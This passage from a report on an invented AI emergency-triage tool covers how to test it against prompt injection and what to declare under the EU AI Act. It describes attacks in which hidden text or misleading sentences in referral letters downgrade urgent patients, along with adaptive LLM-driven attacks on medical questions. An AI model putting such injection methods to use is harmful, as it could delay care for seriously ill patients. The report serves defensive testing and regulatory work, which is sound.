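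Learning is also the reason that none of these figures limits what an adaptive attacker can achieve. Let $\theta(a)$ be the probability that attack $a$ causes a downgrade. A fixed set of $m$ attacks estimates an average, while an adaptive attacker looks for the maximum over the set $A$ of all texts they could write:

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\theta(a_j) \qquad \text{and} \qquad \max_{a \in A}\,\theta(a)$$

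Suppose one wording in 10,000 downgrades every patient and the others have no effect. A test with 300 random wordings would miss it 97% of the time. The provider could then correctly report that at most about 1% of random wordings work, while an attacker who had found the right one would succeed with every letter. A larger fixed set would estimate the average success rate across wordings more precisely, but it would still not measure the success rate of the most effective wording.

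This gap has already appeared in medical tests, where Sakib and colleagues' check against the patient's findings was much less effective once the attacker could rewrite the passage.

### Adaptive testing on a budget

In adaptive testing, people or software revise the attack after seeing each result. This could continue indefinitely, so the provider has to set a budget. For the invented tool, the provider might hire two testers who have attacked language models before and give them ten working days and 2,000 submissions. The testers should know how the defences work and see the level after each attempt. Most real attackers would know less, but some might practise on a similar tool or on the same commercial model.

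The provider should report how much effort an attack took along with its success rate. Suppose the testers caused their first downgrade after 340 submissions and then improved the wording. The provider should test the best version on new patients, because the testers tuned it to the old ones. If it downgraded 41 of 100 new patients, the 95% confidence interval for that wording's success rate would be about 32% to 51%. A successful attack shows that an attacker can do at least this well. If the testers found no successful attack, the provider would know only that this team failed within this budget.

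Software can do part of the testing. In *Addressing Benchmarking Gaps in Large Language Models for Health and Medicine*, Pan, Jian and colleagues (2025) used language models to attack other language models on health questions. They tested 15 models on most tasks and 16 on exam questions.

The exam-question test used 100 questions per model, sampled from those the model had answered correctly. An attacking program had up to five rounds to make the model fail. It read the earlier answers and chose from six methods, such as adding wrong but plausible options, inserting misleading remarks or replacing a measurement with an impossible one. It started from the original question in every round, avoided combinations that had already failed, and stopped at the first wrong answer. The table shows the main results of this test and two others.

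| Starting material | Attack | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Exam questions, 100 per model | Up to five rounds with six methods | Median of 94% of correct answers failed |
| 192 open health questions, six best models | One rewrite aimed at a requirement the model had met | 76% failed on average |
| 415 clinical cases, including triage | One misleading sentence, chosen after the model's first answer | Recommendation changed in 81.1% on average |

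The median exam score before the attacks was 86%, but even o4-mini, the most resistant model, failed under attack on 69% of the questions it had answered correctly. A good exam score therefore gave little information about how a model would respond to an attacker. o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1 rarely failed at the first attempt, and the attacker usually had to combine several methods. A provider that reports only the final failure rate would omit how much effort the attacks took.

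The 94% figure is less alarming than it looks, because if each of five independent rounds had a 43% chance of causing a failure, 94% of questions would fail at least once. Three of the six methods are also poor models of a real threat, as Pan and colleagues acknowledge. The most effective one reverses the question, for example by asking which drug is *not* the best choice. This tests logical consistency, but an attacker would not tamper with a referral letter that way.

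Some of the altered questions were also faulty. Two physicians checked samples and found that 86% of the questions with extra options were valid. Faulty questions are probably more common among the recorded failures than in the samples, because the program stopped at the first apparent failure, and a faulty question could make a right answer look wrong.

The test with one added sentence is closer to the invented tool. Some of the added sentences appealed to authority, as a senior doctor's referral note might, without instructing the model. But the study compared each altered case with the original, not with a version that had a harmless extra sentence, so part of the 81.1% may be instability in the models' answers. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer versions now exist.

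Pan and colleagues barred their attacker from inventing methods outside the fixed list, and they warn that developers could train models to resist those particular methods. Their program is therefore more demanding than a fixed set but weaker than a human attacker who can use any method. The figures for its separate parts add up to roughly $33 to $42 in fees to model companies for running all the tests on one model, excluding the cost of the physicians who wrote cases and checked the alterations. A small provider could run such a program every week and hire human testers only before a release.

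### Grading harm and checking the judge

Software can detect that a level fell from 2 to 3, but a clinician has to judge how the delay could affect that patient. Two clinicians should grade each downgrade separately, without knowing which letters contained an attack, and a third should settle disagreements. Grading six downgrades takes an hour or two, so any provider can complete this stage for the fixed set. The grades are still judgments about written cases, because no real patients were delayed in the test.

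Automated testing can produce thousands of answers, and providers may want a language model to grade them. The model is useful for checking the short written reasons, for example to find those that omit a known heart condition. Providers can count downgrades without it by comparing two numbers.

Such judges work better on some tasks than on others. In Pan and colleagues' study, the automated judge agreed with physicians on 95.9% of 197 answers to open health questions and 93.0% of 200 privacy cases, but a detector for false medical statements classified only 81.9% of 260 examples correctly. On that task, a detector built on a GPT model agreed with physicians more closely than one built on Claude (kappa of 0.64 against 0.37), so the choice of judge could change the result.

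Even a fairly accurate judge can be useless for rare failures. Suppose 2% of the invented tool's reasons are harmful, and the judge detects 83% of those but wrongly flags 20% of harmless ones. These rates are close to those of the detector for false statements. The judge would flag 0.02 × 0.83 + 0.98 × 0.20 = 21% of the reasons, ten times the true share. Pan and colleagues corrected for this kind of error with the Rogan–Gladen formula:

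$$\text{true rate} = \frac{\text{observed rate} + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1}$$

Sensitivity is the share of harmful answers the judge detects (0.83 here), and specificity is the share of harmless answers it does not flag (0.80). The formula turns the 21% back into 2%. But with 300 answers, the interval around the corrected figure would run from zero to about 9%, even if the provider knew the judge's error rates exactly. The correction removes the bias, but the estimate is still too imprecise for a release decision. When failures are common, the correction can raise the estimate. The uncorrected averages in Pan and colleagues' study imply that models made false statements in about 67% of cases, while the paper's overall figure is 74%. This correction probably explains the difference.

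A judge can also perform worse in the main test than in the trial used to choose it. Lee and colleagues' judge returned readable verdicts for all 150 trial items, but many of its verdicts in the main test were unreadable. Its recall for severe harm in the trial was 75%. A provider should check the judge on answers the tool gave under attack, then have clinicians read everything the judge flags and a random sample of the rest.

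### Silent use

In silent use, the tool runs in a hospital on real patients' documents, and the software records the triage levels it assigns without showing them to staff. The test therefore includes scans, missing pages and outdated protocols that nobody would think to invent. Because the nurse triages without seeing the tool's answer, the provider can fairly compare the nurse's level with the tool's.

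Silent use is good for measuring false alarms, because six months at the hospital in the earlier example would cover about 10,000 letters, nearly all of them harmless. Attacks are much too rare to measure this way. If five letters a year contained an attack, a six-month trial would include two or three on average, with about an 8% chance of including none. Testers shouldn't add more attacks by planting altered letters in the live record, because staff might act on them. They can instead send letters about invented patients through a separate copy of the system.

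The trial also can't show how nurses would respond to the tool's advice, because they never see it. The tool may detect a heart attack that the nurse missed, and nobody will look at its output in time. If the hospital alerted staff in such cases, the trial would no longer be silent. The trial mainly requires a connection to the hospital's software, legal approval and clinicians' time to check the results. A small company could run such a trial with one partner hospital, but probably not with several.

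### What the final Omnibus allows

Silent use involves real patients, so the provider needs a legal basis for it. Article 60 of the AI Act allows providers to test high-risk systems in real-world conditions before selling them. It originally covered only the uses in Annex III, as WilmerHale's *Measures in Support of Innovation in the European Union's AI Act* (2024) explains. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the final Omnibus, extended the article to products under Section A of Annex I, which include medical devices. The amended text, on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 60* page, requires the provider to follow a real-world testing plan.

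This changes less for device makers than it seems to, because the Omnibus leaves other EU and national law on such tests in place. According to Osborne Clarke, clinical investigations that follow the MDR typically already count as real-world testing under the official guidance MDCG 2025-6. Providers can carry them out before sale without yet meeting every AI Act obligation. Mondaq's *EU New Guidance on the Interplay Between Medical Device Regulations* adds that the AI Act creates no new requirements for clinical investigations but does require providers to validate accuracy and robustness. A silent trial would meet only part of that requirement, because it contains almost no attacks.

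In the pre-Omnibus version of Article 60 that the law firm Hannes Snellman reproduces, a test may last only as long as necessary and at most six months, with a possible extension. Data may leave the EU only with appropriate safeguards, which matters if the supplier runs the language model on servers outside the EU.

Consent is harder to arrange because Article 61, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 61 Informed Consent to Participate in Testing in Real World Conditions*, requires people to give free and informed consent before they take part. If that applies to the invented tool's silent trial, the patients able to consent would mostly be less ill, and the trial would miss many of the people at levels 1 and 2. The MDR allows consent after the event in some emergencies, but only if taking part could directly benefit the patient, which silent use could not. A provider should settle this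 with the hospital's ethics committee and the device authority before planning the trial's size.

A regulatory sandbox is a controlled programme in which a company develops or tests a system under an authority's supervision. The Omnibus requires every member state, alone or jointly with others, to have at least one in operation by 2 August 2027. The provider and the authority agree on a plan, which can include real-world testing. Data protection authorities and other relevant authorities take part in the supervision. According to WilmerHale, processing personal data in a sandbox must not lead to decisions that affect the people concerned. Silent use meets this condition, but a trial in which nurses act on the tool's advice would not.

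The Omnibus also lets the Commission's AI Office set up an EU-wide sandbox, but the invented tool could not use it. The sandbox is open only to systems that the AI Office supervises. These are mainly systems whose provider also developed the underlying model, and they exclude products covered by Annex I.

The Omnibus moved only machinery to Section B of Annex I (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, 2026), but the pending reform of device law could move medical devices there too. The new Article 60a would then replace Article 60 for them, and each member state could decide whether to allow real-world testing.

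### When another company supplies the model

The provider of the invented tool probably rents its language model. If so, the provider can send text and read answers but can't inspect the model's internal state or training data. The supplier's terms may forbid attacks on the model, or its filters may block test letters before they reach the model. A blocked test letter is evidence that the tool is safe only if the same filter will run in the hospital.

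Article 25(4) of the Act, as amended by the Omnibus, requires the provider and the supplier to specify in a written agreement the information, technical access and other assistance that the provider needs to comply fully. The exemption for free and open-source components does not extend to general-purpose AI models. Article 25(4) doesn't mention notice of updates, so the provider should ask for it explicitly, along with permission to run attacks and a period in which both the old and new versions are available. A small company may still have little bargaining power with a large supplier.

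The main danger is a silent update, in which the supplier replaces the model under the same product name and earlier test results no longer apply to the model handling the letters. Suppliers often offer dated versions that stay fixed for a time, and Pan and colleagues list most of their commercial models in this way. The provider should use such a version where it can and also run a small daily check. If the tool normally gives identical answers to identical input, a set of 50 cases would have a 92% chance of revealing at least one change after an update that changed the level in 5% of cases, but only a 39% chance after one that changed it in 1%.

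Other parts of the tool also change. The table suggests what the provider should repeat.

| Change | Tests to repeat |
|---|---|
| New model version | Accuracy, ordinary variation, all attack tests and harm grading |
| New system prompt or filter | Paired letters, fixed set and adaptive attacks on the changed part |
| New PDF or scanning software | All file types, then the fixed set |
| Revised chest-pain protocol | Accuracy and paired letters for patients with chest pain |
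| New hospital | Its own file types and letters, then silent use |

The fixed test set should include attacks that worked on an earlier version. If they stop working after an update, that is weak evidence of better security, because the testers had tuned them to the old model. The attacks have to be adapted to the new model before the provider can compare the two versions.

Replacing the language model could well count as a significant design change, which would end the exemption for devices already on the market before August 2028. The legal effect is less clear if the supplier changes the model without telling the provider.

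### Whether small providers can do this

A small company could reasonably object that this programme needs security specialists, clinicians, statisticians and a partner hospital, while its product may bring in little money. If only large companies can produce the evidence, hospitals may end up with fewer tools and no better security. The Omnibus partly addresses this objection by letting small firms use a simplified form for their technical documentation, which notified bodies must accept, and meet some quality management requirements in a simpler way. But this relief is limited to paperwork and organisation. Under the amended Article 17, providers must "in any event" respect the rigour and level of protection that compliance requires, and nothing in the Omnibus lowers the Article 15 standard for small firms.

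Shared test sets reduce the work in the early stages of testing. Lee and colleagues have published theirs with the evaluation code, but the poisoned passages are redacted and testers need a separate register to restore them. Only 94 of its 582 attacks through documents met the strict quality criteria, and 488 were borderline. Every attack type in the test portion also appears in the training portion, so the benchmark doesn't show how a model would handle a new type. It also contains no referral letters.

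A useful shared test set for triage would contain letters in real file formats, with triage levels assigned by an expert panel. Hospitals or notified bodies could keep part of the set secret, because developers can tune their products to a public one. Each provider would still have to run the letters through its own complete tool.

Outside testers can run the adaptive stage, and they are less likely than the tool's developers to share the assumptions behind its design. Hiring two people for ten days is expensive for a small company, but it costs much less than a permanent security team. Several providers that use the same model could jointly fund attacks on it, then each pay for a shorter test of their own filters and rules. A national sandbox could help with silent use. The Act generally makes access free for small firms, though the hospital's and clinicians' time still costs money.

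A small provider can therefore do most of this work itself if it can buy some adaptive testing and find one hospital for the silent trial. Cost is a bigger obstacle when the model changes often, since a company that can afford human attackers once a year may not be able to afford them for every update. It could stay on a fixed, dated version of the model for as long as the supplier allows, and run the automated tests between human ones. It could also remove referral letters from the tool's input until it can afford to test them. The tool would then miss the 61-year-old man's heart disease unless he mentioned it himself, but nobody could use his letter to make the tool send him to the waiting room.

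## What the instructions for use should declare

The provider of the invented tool has to decide which test results to give the hospital. The AI Act partly settles this by requiring some information in the instructions for use, which accompany the tool, and much more in a technical file for notified bodies and authorities. Both requirements apply from the same dates as the other high-risk rules, August 2028 for devices and December 2027 for systems under Annex III.

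### What the law requires

Article 15(3) requires providers to declare "the levels of accuracy and the relevant accuracy metrics". Article 13(3) adds robustness and cybersecurity. According to the European Commission's *Article 13* page, the instructions must state the level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity against which the provider has tested the system "and which can be expected", and any known and foreseeable circumstances that may affect that level.

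The accuracy expected in use can differ from the accuracy measured in testing. The invented tool missed 8% of urgent patients in a test on past cases from one department. If another hospital receives lower-quality scans than that department, the tool will probably miss a higher percentage of urgent patients there, and the provider has to warn the hospital.

Article 13(3) mentions metrics only in connection with accuracy, so a provider could argue that describing the level of cybersecurity in words is enough. That argument is plausible, although it is hard to state a "tested and validated" level without giving some test result. The Act doesn't clearly require providers to publish a downgrade rate, so publishing one is best treated as recommended practice.

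The technical file must contain more detail than the instructions for use. According to the European Commission's *Annex IV* page, it must include the test data's main characteristics, the metrics, the test logs, signed and dated test reports, the cybersecurity measures and an explanation of why the performance metrics suit the system. The file also contains the instructions for use, so a notified body can compare what the provider measured with what the provider tells hospitals.

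Other texts only make recommendations. Recital 74, on the European Commission's site, urges providers to keep performance information free of "misleading statements". Recital 72, which Mishcon de Reya reproduces, favours examples of a system's limitations and of its intended and precluded uses. AESIA (2025), the Spanish agency, has a non-binding guide to Article 13. According to Mondaq's summary, *AESIA's specialised technical guides to support compliance*, AESIA's guide 11 advises providers to add high-level cybersecurity recommendations to the instructions. Mondaq reports that, for accuracy, AESIA also suggests model cards and database cards, which are short standard summaries of a model and its data.

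### The contents, item by item

The table shows which items the Act requires and which are good practice.

| Item | Status |
|---|---|
| Intended patients | Required as part of the intended purpose |
| Document types | Required "when appropriate", as input specifications |
| Model and software version | Recommended here; Annex IV requires the system version in the technical file |
| Test data and reference standard | Required "when appropriate" |
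| Accuracy and its metrics | Required |
| Errors by triage level, with intervals | Recommended way of stating accuracy |
| Errors by patient group | Required "when appropriate" |
| Results under ordinary variation | Level of robustness required; choice of measure left open |
| Attacker, attack types, budget and downgrade rate | Level of cybersecurity required; these details recommended |
| Known failures | Required if they affect the expected level or endanger health |
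| Safeguards at the hospital | Required for human oversight and maintenance |
| Events that make the figures void | Partly required, as circumstances that affect the expected level |

The first two items limit where the figures apply. If the provider tested only adults, "emergency patients" is too broad a description of the intended group. If the provider never tested photographed letters, the software should reject them, because busy staff won't remember a warning in the instructions.

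The declaration should state the version because the model's supplier may update the model without notice. The provider could use a release number that changes whenever the model, the system prompt or the scanning software changes. A hospital can then check the number on its screen against the one in the declaration.

Accuracy figures should come with raw counts, so that a hospital can calculate any rate it wants and see how few urgent patients the test included. The most complete way to present the counts is a table with the correct triage level in the rows and the tool's level in the columns. The provider should also state who set the correct levels, where the cases came from and when.

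Article 13(3) requires the instructions to cover patient groups only "when appropriate", but it also requires the provider to disclose any known circumstance of intended use that may lead to risks to health. If the tool misses most urgent asthma patients, the provider has to disclose that, whether or not people with asthma count as a "group" under the Act.

An attack success rate is nearly useless to a hospital unless it also knows what the attacker could alter and see, which attacks the testers tried, and how long they had. AESIA (2025) lists poisoning, evasion, model extraction, supply-chain and denial-of-service attacks, among others, in its cybersecurity guide, and warns readers not to treat the list as complete. The declaration should therefore also name the attacks that the testers did not try.

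The provider should be most restrained when declaring safeguards, because Article 26(1) requires a hospital to follow the tool's instructions, and anything written there becomes work for hospital staff. A provider could try to shift its own security problem to the hospital by writing "staff must check each letter for hidden text", but nurses can't do that because hidden text is invisible on the screen. The provider should include only safeguards that it has seen hospital staff carry out. Annex IV supports this by requiring an assessment of the oversight measures in the technical file.

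Article 13(2) requires instructions to be both "concise" and "complete", which is difficult with this many items. A summary of one or two pages, followed by the full tables, seems a reasonable compromise.

### A specimen for the invented tool

The specimen uses the invented tool's figures from the earlier examples. The release number and the details of its intended use are also invented.

| Item | Declaration |
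|---|---|
| Purpose | Suggests a triage level from 1 to 5 for adults in an emergency department. A nurse sees the patient and decides. |
| Documents | The patient's typed message, referral letters as PDFs or scans, and the hospital's protocols. The tool rejects photographed letters and passes those cases to the nurse. |
| Version | Release 1.4. Any change to the model, prompt or scanning software brings a new number. |
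| Test data | 1,000 past cases from one emergency department, 200 of them urgent. A panel of clinicians set the correct levels. |
| Urgent patients rated non-urgent | 16 of 200 (8%; 95% interval 5.0% to 12.6%) |
| Non-urgent patients rated urgent | 40 of 800 (5%; 3.7% to 6.7%) |
| Known failure: asthma | The tool missed 12 of 15 urgent patients with asthma (80%; 55% to 93%) and 4 of the 185 other urgent patients (2.2%; 0.8% to 5.4%). |
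| Ordinary variation | We tested ten urgent patients in ten equivalent wordings each. The tool missed one patient in eight of the wordings and the other nine in none. |
| Assumed attacker | Can alter one referral letter, but not the protocols or the patient's message |
| Fixed set of attacks | No downgrades in 300 letters, each for a different urgent patient and with a different attack wording. The true rate for similar attacks could be as high as about 1%. |
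| Adaptive attacks | Two testers who knew the defences and saw each result had ten days and 2,000 attempts. They caused the first downgrade after 340. Their best wording then downgraded 41 of 100 new urgent patients (32% to 51%). |
| Not tested | Altered protocols and patient messages, attacks that raise the level, and the effect of the tool's advice on nurses |
| Required at the hospital | A nurse triages anyone with breathing difficulty without the tool and asks every patient with chest pain about heart disease. Patients without a level go to the top of the list. Only named staff can change protocols. |
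| The figures no longer apply after | A new release, a revised protocol (for that complaint), new scanning equipment or a new type of letter |

The specimen also shows gaps in the provider's testing. Ten patients are too few to test ordinary variation. With one of the ten missed, the Wilson interval for the miss rate runs from about 2% to 40%, so the provider can't claim much about robustness until it repeats the test with more patients. The examples divide patients only into urgent and non-urgent, but a real declaration should give errors for all five levels.

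Even with a complete declaration, a product must have an appropriate level of cybersecurity under Article 15, and a notified body could reasonably refuse a tool that one known wording can downgrade in 41% of cases. The provider should repair that weakness before selling the tool. It would then need to run another adaptive round and replace the old result rather than delete the row, because a filter that blocks one wording may not block the next.

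The asthma warning has a similar limit. It instructs the nurse to take over whenever a patient has breathing difficulty, because the asthma may be undiagnosed. This would catch most affected patients, but not one who writes only that she feels exhausted. The warning is a stopgap until the provider fixes the model.

### "94% accurate and protected against prompt injection"

A one-line alternative to the specimen, for the same tool, would be "94% accurate and protected against prompt injection". The 94% is correct as a rounded figure for binary accuracy, but the declaration is still bad for several reasons.

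Declaring only "94% accuracy" omits the metric, which Article 15(3) requires. A hospital could take the figure to mean that the tool finds 94% of urgent patients, when it finds 92%, or that it picks the exact urgency level 94% of the time, when exact agreement may be much lower. The figure also depends mainly on the tool's results for non-urgent patients, because they are the majority.

It gives no counts, so the reader can't tell whether the test included 200 urgent patients or 20. It also doesn't state where the cases came from or which version of the tool was tested, so the hospital can't judge whether the number applies to its own patients and software. An overall figure also doesn't show the asthma failure, which the provider has to disclose.

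"Protected" is worse than the percentage because no test result could contradict it. Without a stated attacker, attack type or budget, the word could describe either a tool with one keyword filter or one that had withstood months of expert attack. Many readers will take it to mean that injection doesn't work, although two people succeeded with it on this tool in only 340 attempts.

The word "and" is also misleading because it suggests that the 94% accuracy, which the provider measured on unaltered letters, still holds when somebody tampers with a letter. An urgent patient whose letter contains the testers' most effective wording has about a two in five chance of being downgraded.

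Lastly, the sentence includes no instructions for the hospital and no expiry date. A nurse who read it would have no reason to take over asthma cases, and the hospital would have no reason to ask for new figures after a model update. Although it contains a correct number, the sentence fits Recital 74's phrase "misleading statements".

### What to keep out of the public text

A declaration that helps hospitals can also help attackers, and the provider has to assume that attackers will read it. Under the Annex III route, the instructions are public by law. The European Commission's *Annex VIII* page lists "electronic instructions for use" among the information providers submit when registering a system, and under Article 71, reproduced on its *Article 71* page, the EU database must make this kind of registered information publicly available. Annex VIII exempts instructions for systems used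 in law enforcement, migration, asylum and border control, but not those for emergency triage.

The database covers systems on the Annex III route. If the device route takes precedence for the invented tool, its instructions may stay out of the database. The instructions would still go to every hospital that buys the tool, so they are unlikely to stay secret.

The provider has to sort the information by what each reader can do with it. A hospital needs to know that letters are a weak point, that the danger is a downgrade, how much effort an attack took and which safeguards reduce the harm, but it doesn't need the successful wording. An intruder who can alter one letter and never sees the resulting level can't make 340 attempts and learn from them. If the provider printed the wording, that intruder could start with an attack that works on two patients in five.

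It is less clear whether the instructions should name the underlying language model. AESIA's cybersecurity guide describes how an attacker who learns enough about a model can use that knowledge to attack it in other ways. Someone who knew which commercial model the invented tool uses could rent the same model and practise on it in private. But the hospital might want the name so that it can follow news about the model's faults. It doesn't need the name to match the figures to its software, because a release number is enough for that, and Article 13(3) doesn't list the model's name among the required contents. Still, many buyers will learn the name from the sales material, so the provider shouldn't rely on keeping it secret.

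| Information | Who should receive it |
|---|---|
| Downgrade rates, assumed attacker, budget, untested attacks | Anyone, in the instructions for use |
| Which file types let hidden text through; how to recognise an attack in the logs | The hospital's security staff, under a confidentiality agreement |
| Successful wordings, full test logs, filter settings, system prompt | The notified body and authorities |

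The confidentiality agreement can only cover extra detail, because the instructions for use must contain everything Article 13 requires. If one file type is so vulnerable that hospitals should stop accepting it, the provider must state that in the instructions too.

Article 78 of the Act requires authorities and notified bodies to respect the confidentiality of what they obtain, including trade secrets and source code (reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 78 Confidentiality*). Margoni and King's *Authority-Mediated Trade Secrecy in the AI Act* (2026) finds that other parts of the Act similarly send sensitive information to narrower audiences under confidentiality. A post on Oxford Law Blogs (2025) argues that confidential disclosure to regulators protects trade secrets while still allowing meaningful oversight. The latter two works are about commercial secrets, but the case for confidentiality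 seems stronger for attack wordings, because a leak could leave a patient with a heart attack in the waiting room rather than just cost the provider money.

Confidentiality can also leave other products exposed, because several may use the same language model and a wording that defeats one may defeat the others. The Act partly addresses this. Under the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 45*, a notified body must give other notified bodies that assess the same types of system relevant information on issues relating to negative results. If one refused a triage tool because of an injection attack, the others should hear about it. They might not if the provider quietly repaired the tool and it then passed the assessment.

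The arrangement works less well under Annex III, where no notified body reads the file. The instructions are also public on that route, so the provider has the most reason to be vague where nobody else checks its work. Although the Act doesn't require it, the provider could pay an independent tester to check the declared figures against the confidential results and publish a short statement that they match.

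### Whether a published attack rate misleads

A security specialist might object to publishing any attack success rate. A result like "no downgrades in 300 letters" doesn't show that a tool is safe, because a fixed test set puts no limit on what an adaptive attacker can achieve. The rate also depends on who did the testing. Suppose one provider hires skilled testers and declares 41%, while a competitor hires beginners for an afternoon and declares 0%. A hospital comparing the two rates would buy the competitor's tool, even if it is the weaker one, and other providers would then have a reason to hire less skilled testers.

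This objection is serious, and it is right about a percentage reported alone. But if the rate is left out, the hospital still has to choose a product, and will rely on a word such as "protected" or assume that a certified product must be safe. Omitting the rate also benefits providers that didn't test, because buyers can't tell them from those that did. If the rate is declared with the testing budget, the buyer can at least ask, for example, why the testers had only an afternoon.

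The instructions have to give some level of cybersecurity, so the provider must choose between a vague description and a measured one. The measured one seems better if the provider follows three rules that the specimen tries to apply: give the effort next to the rate, report the strongest attack the testers found as well as the result of the fixed set, and present that attack as something an attacker can at least match. Hospitals should not rank products by these rates unless the same testers attacked the products with the same budget.

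### How the hospital should use the figures

A hospital can start by converting the percentages into numbers of patients, to see which safeguard deserves staff time. Suppose the hospital in the earlier example, which receives 20,000 letters a year, gets one letter per patient, and a fifth of those patients are urgent. At the declared rate, the tool would rate 320 of the 4,000 urgent patients as non-urgent each year before any nurse corrected it. Across the interval, that number ranges from about 200 to 500. Asthma accounts for three quarters of the misses in the test, so if nurses took over all the asthma cases, about 80 misses would remain.

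The share of patients who are urgent affects how often an urgent rating is correct. In the provider's test, 184 of the 224 patients whom the tool rated urgent were urgent, or 82%. At a hospital where only 7.1% of patients are urgent, as in Wong and Wong's database, an urgent rating would be correct about 58% of the time at the same error rates. Nurses there would see many more false alarms and might start to ignore urgent ratings.

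The hospital should then run a local check before relying on the tool. It could have the tool rate 50 of the hospital's past urgent cases, with levels set by its senior staff. If the declared miss rate of 8% holds locally, eight or more misses would occur only about 4% of the time, so that result would be a good reason to stop and call the provider. Fewer misses would be less informative, because even a local miss rate of 16%, twice the declared figure, would produce eight or more misses only about 56% of the time. A check this small can reveal a severe failure, such as a scanner that garbles every letter, but it can't confirm the declared rate.

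A hospital shouldn't try to repeat the attack tests, which need skilled people and a separate copy of the tool, but it can check the assumptions behind them. The specimen assumes that outsiders can't alter the protocols, so the hospital should find out who can edit them and whether any former employees still can. Article 26(4), on the European Commission's *Article 26* page, makes deployers responsible for input data only as far as they control it. That clearly covers the protocols but can hardly cover the contents of a letter from an outside practice, though the hospital does decide how such letters reach the tool.

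Article 26 also requires the hospital to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. For the invented tool, this means a nurse must be free to overrule it without justifying each change. The hospital should count how often nurses overrule the tool for each complaint and each sender. A sudden rise for letters from one practice could be the first sign of tampering, or of a new letter template that the tool misreads.

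The hospital must keep the automatic logs it controls for at least six months. Six months may be too short, because an instruction stored in a patient's record could affect a visit a year later. But the logs contain health data, and data protection law may limit how long the hospital can keep them. The instructions for use must explain, where relevant, how to collect, store and interpret the logs. For this tool, they should explain how to find the original letter, the extracted text and the protocol version for any patient.

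### When something goes wrong

Suppose a nurse notices that the tool has put the 61-year-old man with the tight chest at level 4. She moves him to level 2, and a colleague finds white text in his letter. Nobody has been harmed, so this probably isn't a serious incident. But if the hospital has reason to consider that the tool, used according to the instructions, may present a risk to health or safety, Article 26(5) requires it to suspend use and to inform the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority without undue delay. Staff therefore need a way to return to ordinary triage within minutes.

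If the man had waited and died, the hospital would have to inform the provider "immediately". The Commission opened a consultation on draft guidance (European Commission, *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025). Under the draft, "immediately" means within 24 hours, according to Taylor Wessing (2025).

The European Commission's *Article 73* page lists the provider's deadlines for reporting to the authorities. The general limit is 15 days after the provider or, where applicable, the deployer becomes aware of a serious incident, and the limit after a death is 10 days. For medical devices, however, Article 73(10) restricts these reports to breaches of fundamental rights obligations, because device law has its own reporting system. If the model is regulated as a medical device, the man's death would ordinarily be reported through that system. Article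 26(5) has no matching exception to the hospital's duty to inform the provider.

Where Article 73 applies, a provider that learns of an attack must inform the authorities before making any change to the system that could affect a later evaluation of the causes, even if it wants to block the attack at once in every hospital. The hospital can help by saving the original file before anyone prints, rescans or re-exports the letter, since any of those steps may destroy the hidden text.
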